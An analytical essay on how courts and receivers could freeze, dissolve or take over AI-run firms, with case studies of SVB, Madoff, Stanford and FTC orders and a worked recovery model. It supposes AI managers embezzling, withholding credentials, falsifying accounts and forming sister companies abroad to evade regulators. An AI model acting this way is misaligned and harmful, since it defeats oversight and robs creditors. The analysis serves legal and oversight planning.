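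The new model could repeat the old one's mistakes. If it learns the business from its predecessor's notes, it may accept false statements or follow instructions that an outsider planted there. It may also be as easy to manipulate as the newsroom vending machine. If a firm uses several agents, as Andon Labs' businesses do, replacing only the lead agent could leave the old purchasing agent placing orders. The new manager should therefore cancel every agent's access and restore it one agent at a time.

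Keeping the old AI is the cheapest choice at first, because it already knows the suppliers and customers. The new manager could let it propose decisions but take away its power to make payments, sign contracts and change passwords. Reviewing the wholesaler's 400 daily proposals at 30 seconds each would take a person three hours and twenty minutes and cost about $133 a day. But someone who reviews 400 proposals in a row may start approving them without thinking. It would be safer to let the AI handle routine orders below a fixed amount and have a person look closely at the rest.

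This choice also carries the greatest risk of deception. An AI that can't spend money can still leave out a bill or recommend a favored supplier, and the person checking its work may depend on it for the facts. A receiver also shouldn't assume that the system will follow written instructions, as TechSpot cites recent incidents in which AI agents hacked other companies. The limits on its access have to be built into the bank account and the computers.

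| Who makes the decisions | Main cost | Main risk | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | Wages, and slower decisions | Mistakes and missed orders | A small firm, or the first few days at a larger one |
| A different model | Setup, testing and supervision | Inherited errors and new weaknesses | A firm with too many decisions for people |
| The old AI with less authority | Review of its proposals | Misleading advice or a way around the limits | A firm whose AI did nothing dishonest |

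The reason for the takeover should guide the choice of manager. If the firm ran out of money or its owners quarreled, the old AI may still be usable under spending limits. If the AI falsified accounts, the new manager should keep a copy of it as evidence and remove it from the business. For an ordinary firm, a cautious plan would be to put people in charge of payments and urgent orders at once, while testing a new model on the rest of the work.

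If an AIC keeps its old AI but a person has to approve every decision, the software may no longer count as an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that acts "without routine human supervision or intervention". The 30-day period might then start to run even though the AI is still working. The new manager could reduce that risk by letting the AI make small purchases alone, but would then have to trust it with some money.

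## How long takeovers take and what they recover

Creditors care about the day someone new takes control of the firm and the day their money arrives, which can be years apart. The government took over Silicon Valley Bank in a day, and customers could withdraw all their money after one weekend. A receiver's team also entered Allen Stanford's investment firm in a day, but his victims waited more than four years for a first payment. After seventeen years, they have recovered about half of what the courts agree they lost.

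### Silicon Valley Bank: one weekend

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was the third-largest bank failure in American history, according to Carpenter and Contino (2023), in *Financial Institution Insolvency and the Federal Response to the Regional Bank Failures*. On Wednesday, March 8, 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold. By Thursday evening depositors had withdrawn $42 billion and queued another $100 billion in withdrawals for Friday. These figures come from Gruenberg (2024), in *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Regional Bank Failures of 2023*, a speech by the chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. Insurance covered less than a tenth of SVB's deposits, so most customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly.

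California's banking regulator closed SVB on Friday and appointed the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC (2023) immediately moved the insured deposits to a new bank and promised customers access to them by Monday. On Sunday the government decided to protect the uninsured deposits too. By Monday morning the FDIC had put all the deposits and nearly all the assets into a "bridge bank", a temporary bank whose board the FDIC appoints. It had also removed SVB's senior managers and named Tim Mayopoulos, a former head of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, chief executive. Cash machines, checks and online banking worked as before. Two weeks later the FDIC sold the bridge bank's deposits and loans to First Citizens Bank.

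This speed depended on powers that Congress and the states had created long before. A regulator can close a failing bank without suing it first. By statute, the FDIC then acquires the powers of the bank's shareholders, directors and officers, so nobody has to draft and negotiate an order like StraightPath's. The FDIC can also move the bank's whole business, including its contracts, to a bridge bank. The day after SVB reopened, the FDIC reminded suppliers that the law required them to keep performing their contracts.

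The FDIC also had money. It must normally choose the cheapest way to deal with a failed bank, but a "systemic risk exception" lets it spend more to protect the financial system. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) explains that the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must recommend the exception, and the Treasury secretary decides after consulting the president. The FDIC estimates that it absorbed $16.7 billion in losses that uninsured depositors at SVB and Signature Bank would otherwise have suffered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). Other banks had to repay the insurance fund through a special charge.

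Preparation probably mattered less than these powers. The FDIC's inspector general (FDIC OIG) found that the agency had not met all its staffing and technology needs for large regional failures and had not coordinated its divisions well enough. Hill, a later head of the FDIC, has said that SVB and Signature kept losing deposits and value even after the FDIC quickly took control, a problem he compares to a "melting ice cube". He would rather the FDIC sell a failed bank over the weekend than run it.

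An ordinary firm has no equivalent of this system. No agency examines the caterer's books, no insurance fund can repay its customers, and nobody can move its fourteen weddings and kitchen lease to a bridge company over a weekend. An applicant has to find a legal ground, gather evidence and persuade a judge. The same would be true of most AI-run firms, though the FDIC could presumably take over an insured bank run by an AI system, just as it took over SVB. Delaware's draft would let the sandbox's administrator dissolve an AIC quickly, but would provide no fund to pay its creditors and no bridge company to continue its business.

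### Madoff and Stanford: seventeen years

Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford both ran Ponzi schemes, in which the operator pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Madoff's collapsed with his arrest on December 11, 2008. Texas Lawbook reports that Stanford's ended on February 17, 2009, when Kevin Sadler, a lawyer for the receiver Ralph Janvey, walked into the Houston office with dozens of federal agents.

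Irving Picard, the Madoff trustee, publishes detailed accounts. The main Madoff figures come from his *Trustee's Thirty-Fifth Interim Report* (2026), and the latest recovery total comes from the Madoff Trustee (2026) website. The Stanford totals come from a court filing by the receiver's side, *Joint Reply Brief of Appellants* (2026). *17 Years, Half Our Savings Lost* (2026), a victims' petition, takes its payment and fee figures from the receiver's reports, though its organizers are campaigning against those fees.

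| | Madoff | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | About $17.5 billion in principal, by the trustee's 2014 count; $20.3 billion in approved claims by March 2026 | About $5 billion |
| Recovered | $15.5 billion by August 2026, including agreed settlements | $2.8 billion |
| Paid out | $15.4 billion by March 2026, including $851 million in insurance advances | $1.65 billion in eleven rounds; a twelfth, of up to $339 million, began in April 2026 |
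| Share of an approved claim paid | 73 percent, but 100 percent for claims up to $1.8 million | About 47 percent once the twelfth round is complete, plus 2.6 percent from liquidators in Antigua |
| Fees and expenses | $2.8 billion, which an industry fund paid | $575 million, out of the recoveries |
| Years since the collapse | Almost 18 | Almost 18 |

IBTimes UK's *Bernie Madoff Victims' Recovery Rises to Nearly $10.5bn* reports an estimate that Madoff's customers lost $17.5 billion. That figure excludes the imaginary profits on their statements. Approved claims have since passed it, probably in part because customers who return earlier withdrawals can then claim for the money they gave back.

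Most of the money came from outsiders. Janvey began with little cash and recovered nearly $2 billion of his $2.8 billion through lawsuits, mainly against banks. According to Fortune (2018), Picard raised most of his money by suing customers who had withdrawn more than they deposited. An asset freeze alone would have secured only a small part of either total, because the rest had left the firms long before anyone could freeze it.

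Lawsuits on that scale take years. Stanford's victims got their first payments in 2013, and about $1 million had been sent by that September (Insurance Journal, 2013). By April 2021 Janvey had distributed $443 million, according to *Stanford Ponzi Scheme Recovery Tops $1 Billion With Help From Insurers* (Insurance Journal, 2021). An investor with a $100,000 approved claim has received about $40,000 from the first eleven rounds and can expect another $7,000 from the twelfth, all without interest. Stanford International Bank's liquidators are still suing a Swiss bank and cannot predict when the court will rule, according to their *JLs Report To Creditors June 2026* (2026).

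The petition contrasts Janvey's fees in the Stanford case with the Madoff case, in which the trustee took nothing from the recoveries. Costs were similar, at about 18 cents for every dollar recovered in Madoff and 20 cents in Stanford, but the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), an industry-financed organization that protects brokerage customers, covered the costs in Madoff. Fortune reported that Picard, the Madoff trustee, has said the effort would have stalled years ago without SIPC's money. No such fund would finance the takeover of an AI-run wholesaler.

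Janvey and his advisers have billed for more than 540,000 hours. The trial judge withheld part of their fees until the results were clear, then paid only half of what he had withheld. They appealed, calling the recovery extraordinary. The SEC defended the cut, partly because investors had waited fifteen years to recover a significant part of their losses.

Madoff's suppliers, employees and tax authorities have recovered much less than his customers. They and others filed about $1.7 billion in general claims, and the estate has no money to pay them. The customers have first claim on a special fund, but an AI-run firm's creditors would normally have no such fund unless the firm were a brokerage.

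### Why payment takes so long

After collecting money, a receiver has to decide who gets it. Victims file claims, the receiver checks them against the firm's records, and the judge approves a plan for dividing the money. According to the SEC bulletin, courts often divide it in proportion to each investor's net loss. A victim who misses the claims deadline usually gets nothing.

Disputes also hold up money that the receiver already has. In August 2026 Picard was keeping $566 million in reserve because of three claims that depended on unfinished lawsuits. He could not safely pay that money to other customers until he knew whether the claimants would win.

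A court appointed a receiver for MJ Capital, a Florida Ponzi scheme, in August 2021. Investors filed 13,058 claims for $239 million, and the receiver rejected or cut $74 million of that, according to the MJ Capital receivership (2026). Nearly five years after the appointment, the receivership was still preparing to distribute money from a settlement with the bank Wells Fargo.

No public dataset appears to track what SEC receivers recover or how long they take. The nearest thing to a benchmark comes from a Minnesota court, which said in the 2021 case of another Ponzi operator, Tom Petters, that a recovery of just over 30 percent was among the best results in large fraud cases. Janvey's lawyers quote this remark to defend their fees, so they had reason to choose a low benchmark, but it suggests that Madoff's 73 percent is far from normal.

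Famous cases are a poor sample for other reasons too. A huge fraud leaves behind banks and wealthy customers worth suing, and it attracts lawyers willing to spend a decade suing them. A receiver for a $5 million fraud might spend most of the money he recovers on accountants. FTX's customers were also lucky, since they did well largely because its investments rose in value. A fair study would follow every receivership ordered in a given year to its end, including those that paid nothing.

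### How clawbacks work

A receiver or trustee starts a clawback by tracing property that left the firm, then finds a legal ground for demanding it back.

| Ground | What the receiver or trustee must prove | Usual look-back period |
|---|---|---|
| Actual fraud | The firm moved the property in order to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors | Two years under the Bankruptcy Code; often four under state law |
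| Less than fair value | The firm received too little in return while it was insolvent | The same |
| Preference, mainly in bankruptcy | The firm paid an old debt shortly before filing, so one creditor got more than its share | 90 days, or a year for insiders |

Suppose the caterer's manager moved $15,000 of customers' deposits into a personal account last month, which is a simple case of actual fraud. Suppose also that three years ago, when the caterer was already insolvent, it paid the manager's brother $12,000 for a van worth $4,000. A receiver could demand the $8,000 difference without proving that anyone meant to cheat. The van purchase is too old for the Bankruptcy Code's two-year period, but a bankruptcy trustee can also use state law.

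If a caterer pays its butcher $10,000 for overdue bills thirty days before filing for bankruptcy, a trustee may be able to recover the payment as a preference and divide it among all the creditors, even though the butcher did nothing wrong. The butcher can keep the money by showing that the payment followed the two businesses' normal practice.

Settlements in the Madoff case show how the look-back periods work. Trotanoy Investment Company returned all of the $29 million it had withdrawn in the 90 days before Madoff's firm collapsed. Alpha Prime Fund returned $76 million, everything it had received in the two years before the collapse. Thybo paid back three-quarters of the $62 million it had withdrawn over six years, the period that New York law then allowed.

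Ponzi schemes make actual fraud easier to prove. Courts generally presume that the operator meant to defraud creditors, since every payment to an old investor leaves less for the new ones. Recipients may still have a defense if they gave fair value and acted in good faith. An investor who deposited $100,000 and withdrew $130,000 can usually keep the $100,000, because the firm owed it, but not the $30,000 of invented profit.

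An investor who did not act in good faith can lose the principal as well. Gary Magness, a Denver billionaire, withdrew $79 million from Stanford's bank before it collapsed. The Texas Supreme Court held that an investor who has reason to suspect fraud cannot claim good faith without investigating, even if an investigation would have found nothing. A federal appeals court then refused Magness a new trial on the issue. Texas Lawbook reports that the dispute had lasted twelve years.

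### Traders Domain

The receiver for Traders Domain, a currency-trading business, is at an earlier stage. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such trading, sued the business in September 2024. It alleges that at least 2,046 American customers deposited at least $283 million and that the operators used new deposits to pay earlier customers. A Florida court appointed the receiver that October.

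The receiver sued eleven recipients in Texas on July 22, 2026, according to *Receiver sues to recover alleged Traders Domain Ponzi profits* (Romero, 2026). The complaint attributes $5.6 million to one defendant, $2.5 million to a trust and $1.2 million to a technology company. Another defendant allegedly took out $96,340 more than he had put in. The receiver argues that the recipients gave nothing of equal value for investors' money and says they ignored his letters asking for it back. He does not accuse any of them of running the fraud. No court has ruled on the allegations.

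The receiver sued 21 months after his appointment. Texas normally allows four years to challenge a transfer, and the alleged fraud began in November 2019. Because of the delay, he may be unable to recover some of the earlier payments, those made before July 2022, unless an exception applies, such as the extra time Texas gives for some frauds that nobody could have discovered sooner.

### Companies that can copy themselves

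Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argue in a 2026 paper that AI-run companies, which they call "machine corporations" or M-corps, could exploit such delays. In their scenario, as Markovic (2026) describes it in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already recognizes DAOs, and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator goes after one, the group immediately files court challenges, moves any assets the regulator could reach to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them.

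*Human Indignity* (2018) quotes an earlier version of this argument by LoPucki, who pointed out that some places will register a company in an hour for $70. If copies of an algorithmic company exist in three countries, seizing the assets of one doesn't affect the others.

A state can dissolve any corporation it creates, so *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the public already has an off-switch for AI-run corporations. That is true of a single company, but the state may have no power over a sister company in the Marshall Islands, and dissolving the first company does not retrieve money that has already moved there.

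*How to Count AIs* (2026), by Arbel, Salib and Goldstein, who proposed the A-corp, gives a stronger reply, which is that a copied AI does not automatically have any assets. The original has to give the copy some of its own, leaving itself less to spend. The paper assumes that AI systems operate through A-corps, but the point about money applies more widely. An AI-run firm with $1 million can form a thousand companies, but together they will still have at most $1 million, minus fees. Each transfer also gives a receiver something to trace.

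Hoel and Aguirre's argument therefore depends on speed. A receiver has three main legal ways to respond to a firm that scatters its assets, and each can work eventually.

### Extending the receivership

A judge can add sister companies to an existing receivership. The MJ Capital court added an affiliate 63 days after the original order. In a Texas case over the investment company Nanban Ventures, the judge appointed a receiver in March 2024 and added more companies eleven months later, in February 2025, according to Box's *Receiver's Tenth Quarterly Report*. An AI system that formed one company an hour could create about 1,500 in 63 days, for roughly $106,000 at LoPucki's price.

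It would be faster for the first order to cover every company the AI system controls, including any it forms later. The SEC obtained a similarly worded order against Timothy Barton, a Texas property developer it sued in 2022, which put companies he controlled directly or indirectly into receivership. The Fifth Circuit threw out that order in 2023 and held that any new receivership could include only companies that had benefited from money traceable to the alleged fraud. In March 2026, the court was still deciding Barton's challenges to property sales (Fifth Circuit, 2026).

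A bank may also be unable to tell which accounts a broadly worded order covers. It can block an account when the order names the customer, but it may not know that a week-old company called Blue Harbor Trading belongs to the same AI system. The receiver has to discover the connection and tell the bank, and the money may move again in the meantime.

### Treating separate companies as one

A court can also disregard the legal separation between companies that one person or group has used as a single business. In bankruptcy, a judge can combine the companies' assets and debts, which lawyers call substantive consolidation. Picard's case combines the Madoff firm with Madoff's personal bankruptcy in this way.

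M-corps might be unusually easy to combine. If the same AI system made every decision, moved money among the companies without contracts and kept one set of records, a receiver would have good evidence that the companies weren't really separate. But each company can demand a hearing, and an honest supplier that extended credit to one of them can object to sharing that company's assets with the creditors of the others. A judge might need months to resolve these disputes, and a group of M-corps could file a challenge for every company on the first day.

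### Suing to get the money back

A gift to a sister company is close to a perfect clawback case because the firm received nothing in return and, if it was insolvent, the receiver doesn't need to prove intent. That matters because Hoel and Aguirre warn that evidence of an M-corp's intent could lie in reasoning logs that run to millions or billions of documents, some of which people may be unable to read. The sister company would also struggle to claim good faith if the same AI system managed both sides of the transfer.

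The receiver would probably win such a case but might still collect nothing. By the time of the judgment, the sister company could have moved the money on through one or more other companies. The law lets a trustee pursue later recipients, but someone who paid fair value in good faith, without knowing the transfer could be reversed, can keep the property. Picard is still suing banks, including Citibank and Natixis, as later recipients of Madoff money.

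### Slowing the money down

All three answers begin after the money has moved. Hoel and Aguirre would rather prevent the problem by requiring every company to name a person who actually controls it and answers for its conduct. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that corporate law already relies on this connection, since responsibility for a corporation's conduct ultimately traces back to identifiable people. Hoel and Aguirre also suggest that stricter international money-laundering rules could cut M-corps off from banks. Their proposals would help a receiver because somebody would have to answer questions and could be jailed for disobeying the court.

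They acknowledge two unsolved problems. People might accept money to pose as the responsible human, and it is unclear how far one country can restrict companies formed in another. As Markovic notes, they are advocates for one side. Their scenario is a prediction, with no reported example.

The scenario may also underestimate how much the companies would depend on slower institutions. Registering a company can take an hour, but a bank that checks who controls each new customer may take days or weeks to open an account. Cryptocurrency avoids that delay until the companies need to pay rent or buy goods from a supplier that wants dollars. The AI-run wholesaler also couldn't move a warehouse full of stock to the Marshall Islands in a second, so it would be much easier to catch than a firm that held only cryptocurrency.

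Creditors might also find someone else to sue, as Stanford's victims did. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. Creditors could then recover more from a human owner or software company with money of its own than from what is left in the firm. But such a lawsuit might take years, even if the receiver took control of the firm in an afternoon.

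## One AI-run firm under a freeze, a dissolution and a takeover

The argument for taking over an AI-run firm has five premises:

1. A court can act in time, before the AI manager has moved most of the money.
2. The AI loses practical control of the firm, as well as its legal authority.
3. The business can run without it.
4. The most important contracts survive the change of manager.
5. The value that the takeover keeps exceeds its cost.

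A takeover usually costs more than a freeze or a dissolution, so the fifth premise is true only if the takeover saves enough extra value to cover the difference. The case for either cheaper remedy depends on fewer of the premises.

| Premise | Freeze alone | Dissolution | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court acts in time | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| The AI loses practical control | Only over the money | Needed | Needed |
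| The business runs without it | Not needed | Only until the firm closes | Needed |
| Key contracts survive | Not needed | Only those it finishes or sells | Needed |
| Value kept exceeds cost | Needed, but the cost is low | Needed | Needed, at the highest cost |

A freeze followed by a takeover also needs all five, but only the freeze has to be fast.

If each of the five premises had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, all five would be true only about a third of the time. In practice they are linked, since a slow court gives the AI more time to hide its credentials. Failure is also rarely total. If the business can't run without the AI, a receiver can still close it and collect what customers owe, but a receiver who can't cut off the AI's access to the accounts is in much worse trouble.

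The fourth premise depends partly on whether license owners consent and partly on which legal route is used. According to the National Law Review, a receiver may lack some of a bankruptcy trustee's powers over contracts.

### The wholesaler in figures

Suppose the wholesaler's AI manager has been sending the firm's money to an outside account, and a creditor goes to court. All figures below are assumptions chosen to show how the comparison works. Hours are counted from the creditor's first request to the court.

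| Assumption | Figure |
|---|---|
| Bank deposits | $600,000 |
| Cryptocurrency that only the AI can move | $200,000 |
| Money that customers owe | $200,000 |
| Profit on unfinished contracts if the old AI performed them all | $250,000 |
| Money the AI takes from the bank | $2,000 an hour until someone stops it |
| Time until the bank blocks the account under a freeze | 5 hours |
| Time until a receiver has control | 50 hours |
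| Time until a dissolution puts a person in charge | 240 hours |
| Share of the coins for which that person or a receiver finds the keys | 50 percent |
| Share of customers' debts collected | 50 percent under a freeze alone, 80 percent with a person in charge |
| Replacement manager's efficiency | 60 percent of the old AI's contract profit |
| Share of contract profit from work short enough to finish during a dissolution | 20 percent |
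| Contract profit lost if a freeze halts the business before a receiver arrives | $400 an hour |
| Professional costs | $30,000 for a freeze, $100,000 for a dissolution, $200,000 for a takeover, $220,000 for a freeze and then a takeover |

The creditors' net recovery is then:

*Net recovery = assets secured + contract profit kept − losses during delay − professional costs*

Here, "assets secured" means what each remedy could reach if it took effect immediately. Money that leaves before the remedy actually takes effect counts as a loss during delay, so no loss is counted twice.

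| Thousands of dollars | Freeze alone | Dissolution | Takeover | Freeze, then takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank deposits | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0 | 200 × 50% = 100 | 200 × 50% = 100 | 200 × 50% = 100 |
| Customers' debts | 200 × 50% = 100 | 200 × 80% = 160 | 200 × 80% = 160 | 200 × 80% = 160 |
| **Assets secured** | 700 | 860 | 860 | 860 |
| **Contract profit kept** | 0 | 250 × 20% × 60% = 30 | 250 × 60% = 150 | 250 × 60% = 150 |
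| Money the AI takes | 5 × 2 = 10 | 240 × 2 = 480 | 50 × 2 = 100 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Profit lost while frozen | – | – | – | 45 × 0.4 = 18 |
| **Losses during delay** | 10 | 480 | 100 | 28 |
| **Professional costs** | 30 | 100 | 200 | 220 |
| **Net recovery** | 660 | 310 | 710 | 762 |

Freezing the money first and then taking over the firm recovers $102,000 more than a freeze alone. The receiver gets $100,000 in coins, another $60,000 from customers and $150,000 in contract profit. But the receiver costs $190,000 more, and the freeze costs the business $18,000 before the receiver arrives.

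Dissolution does badly almost entirely because it is slow. Suppose the judge froze the account after five hours and appointed someone on the tenth day to wind up the firm, at a total professional cost of $120,000. Even if the wholesaler lost every contract in the meantime, its creditors would recover $730,000, only $32,000 less than with a freeze followed by a takeover. Most of the benefit in this example comes from having a person collect the property rather than from keeping the business open.

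The calculation leaves out the damages that customers could claim for broken contracts. Those claims would leave less for each of the other creditors, so omitting them makes the freeze and the dissolution look better than they should. The calculation also leaves out clawbacks, which might eventually recover some of the money the AI took.

### Where the ranking changes

In this table, each input changes while the others keep their starting values.

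| Input | Starting value | Where the ranking changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hours until a receiver has control | 50 | Below 17.5, a takeover alone comes first. Above 75, it falls behind a freeze alone, and above 250, behind a dissolution. Above 305, a freeze alone also beats a freeze and then a takeover. |
| Share of assets reachable only by key | 20 percent | Below 10 percent, a freeze alone beats a takeover alone. Above 51 percent, a dissolution beats a freeze alone. Above 75 percent, a takeover alone comes first, and above 77 percent, a dissolution also beats a freeze and then a takeover. |
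| Replacement manager's efficiency | 60 percent | Below 40 percent, a freeze alone beats a takeover alone. Below 19 percent, it also beats a freeze and then a takeover. |

A takeover alone would recover $810,000 if the receiver gained control instantly, and $2,000 less for every hour of delay. After 75 hours, it would recover $660,000, the same as a freeze alone. Freezing the account first reduces the loss to $400 an hour, so the receiver has almost thirteen days to gain control before the freeze alone would have been better. If the receiver can gain control within 17.5 hours, a separate, earlier freeze would cost more than it saves.

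The second input depends on how the wholesaler divides its money between the bank and the coins. Moving $100,000 from the bank into coins reduces the amount a freeze secures by the full $100,000, because a freeze can't reach coins without the key. It reduces the amount a takeover secures by only $50,000, because the receiver finds half the keys. At 10 percent the two remedies tie at $760,000. When nearly everything is in coins, too little is left in the bank for an early freeze to be worth its cost.

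The number of keys the receiver finds matters more than the number of coins. If the receiver found none, a takeover alone would recover $610,000, less than the freeze. A freeze followed by a takeover would recover $662,000, only $2,000 more than the freeze alone. Precautions such as a wallet that an independent custodian can help open could therefore determine whether a takeover is worth paying for.

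The replacement manager's efficiency is the percentage of the old AI's contract profit that the new manager earns, and it has to cover wages, slower decisions and missed orders. Each percentage point is worth $2,500, so a takeover alone at 40 percent recovers $50,000 less than at 60 percent, and the same amount as a freeze alone. For keeping the wholesaler open to be better than a freeze followed by a dissolution, efficiency would have to be at least 47 percent.

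Delay and low efficiency together reduce the recovery most when nobody has frozen the money. A receiver who took 100 hours and achieved 40 percent efficiency would recover $692,000 after an early freeze, but only $560,000 without one.

### When the AI is the business

Now suppose the firm sells daily price forecasts that only its own AI system can produce, and the same system manages the company. The firm has $100,000 in the bank, customers owe it $100,000, and it has no cryptocurrency. Its subscriptions would earn $800,000 in profit with the old AI, but only 10 percent of that with a replacement. The other assumptions stay the same, except that the AI can't take more than the firm has in the bank.

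| Thousands of dollars | Freeze alone | Dissolution | Takeover | Freeze, then takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank deposits | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Customers' debts | 50 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Contract profit kept | 0 | 800 × 20% × 10% = 16 | 800 × 10% = 80 | 800 × 10% = 80 |
| Losses during delay | 10 | 100 | 100 | 28 |
| Professional costs | 30 | 100 | 200 | 220 |
| **Net recovery** | 110 | −4 | −40 | 12 |

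The freeze ranks first here, and a takeover alone costs creditors more than it brings in. The second and third premises now conflict, because removing more of the AI leaves less of the business. A receiver who arrived after an early freeze would need a replacement for the AI that earned about 22 percent of the old profit to match the freeze alone.

The receiver could avoid much of the loss by taking away the AI's power over money and contracts while letting it keep forecasting. If that preserved 70 percent of the subscription profit, a freeze and then a takeover would recover $492,000. But an AI that had falsified the accounts might also have falsified its forecasts, so the receiver would have to test them before selling more.

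If the firm owns the software, the receiver could also sell it. At a price above $98,000, a freeze followed by a takeover would be better than a freeze alone. But someone winding up the firm after a freeze could make the same sale with lower professional costs, leaving creditors $38,000 better off than after a takeover. So if the AI has to stop working altogether, closing this firm and selling its software is the better choice.

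### One order for the money, the managers and the building

The FTC regularly asks judges to combine these remedies. The emergency orders it seeks typically freeze the money, appoint a temporary receiver and let FTC staff and the receiver enter the firm's offices immediately. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California granted the agency such an order in May 2026, titled *Order re Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order with Asset Freeze*. The receivership lawyer Daniel Coyle, quoted by DailyDAC, calls the freeze "absolutely crucial" because it keeps the property from shrinking before the receiver gains control.

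The case against American Tax Service shows the timing. Terrance Selb and Tyler Bennett ran the business, and Stephen Donell was the receiver.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 6, 2025 | The FTC and Nevada file their case |
| October 7 | The judge signs the combined order |
| October 9 | The firm has nearly 80,000 more misleading letters printed and mailed |
| October 10 | The FTC and Donell enter the offices, and the banks receive the order |
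| November 20 | The judge extends the freeze and makes Donell permanent receiver |
| June 2, 2026 | The court receives a proposed settlement with Selb and Bennett |

The FTC's *Plaintiffs' Supplemental Memorandum in Support of a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) describes the events of October 9 and the entry the next day. The team redirected the phone lines and sent the sales staff home, so nobody would be there to sell to people who answered the new letters. The later dates come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order Modifying Preliminary Injunction* (2026) and *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026).

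Entry came about four days after filing, longer than the 75 hours after which a takeover of the wholesaler would recover less than a freeze. But that comparison assumed that a freeze could reach the bank much sooner than a receiver could reach the firm, and at American Tax Service both happened on the same day. If a freeze and a takeover of the wholesaler each took effect after 96 hours, the freeze would recover $478,000 and the takeover $618,000. The FTC can also move faster. In its 2020 case against Success By Health, its staff and the receiver's team entered an office in Nevada at about 1:45 p.m. on the day the judge granted the order, according to BehindMLM.

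Acting quickly could not recover the money Selb and Bennett had already spent. The freeze caught about $10.5 million at banks and other financial institutions. That was less than 7 percent of the $153.7 million that the firm estimated, in its own planning document, it had taken from customers since 2018, according to the FTC's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to the Individual Defendants' Emergency Motion* (2025). Under the proposed settlement, the two men would surrender about $8 million in cash and some other assets. The judgment against them is for $77.7 million, but the FTC agreed to suspend the rest because they can't pay it.

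The business did not keep running either. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada ordered Donell to suspend any operations that he judged could not continue legally and profitably. Selb and Bennett asked the judge to make him keep the firm open and finish customers' tax returns. The FTC replied that Donell should first decide whether a lawful business was possible, and in the meantime he helped customers find alternatives. A judge could handle an AI-run firm the same way, first securing its money and records, then using the receiver's early reports to decide whether to run or close the business. By then the judge would know more about what the wholesaler's example has to assume, especially how well the business works without its AI.

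One clause would be particularly useful against an AI that creates sister companies. It let Donell treat another company as part of the receivership if he found that it had done related business and that a defendant controlled it. If a warning might lead someone to hide the company's property and records, he could secure them before telling the company. The company could then challenge his decision in court. Selb and Bennett also had to disclose any new company before creating or running it.

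Because the judge hears only one side at first, a combined order can do great harm if the agency is wrong, as the SEC was in DEBT Box. The law firm Ifrah Law objects that these orders can effectively shut down a legitimate business on fairly modest proof, often just screenshots of its advertisements.

A firm can also recover from such an order. Butterfly Labs sold computers for producing bitcoin, and more than 20,000 customers had paid for machines that had not arrived by September 2013, according to an FTC complaint. The agency sued on September 15, 2014, as Cbh recounts in *FTC v. Butterfly Labs*. Three days later a judge in Missouri froze the company's assets, and a temporary receiver took charge. When someone asked on Twitter why the company was still selling machines, FTC (2014) staff answered that the accounts were frozen and should not be accepting payments. The receiver of an AI-run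 firm could have the same problem on a larger scale if the firm's software kept taking orders that nobody could fill.

In October, after talks with the FTC, Butterfly Labs began filling existing orders under the receiver's supervision but could not take new customers, according to *Butterfly Labs to Resume Limited Business Operations* (2014). In early November the judge gave the receiver total control of the company's assets, as Pick (2014) reports in *Court Order approves liquidation of Butterfly Labs' bitcoins, takeover of business*. In December the judge refused the FTC's request to continue the restrictions. He let the company resume business without a receiver while the lawsuit continued, provided it reported to the court periodically, according to CoinDesk's *Court Strikes Down FTC Request for More Butterfly Labs Oversight* (2014).
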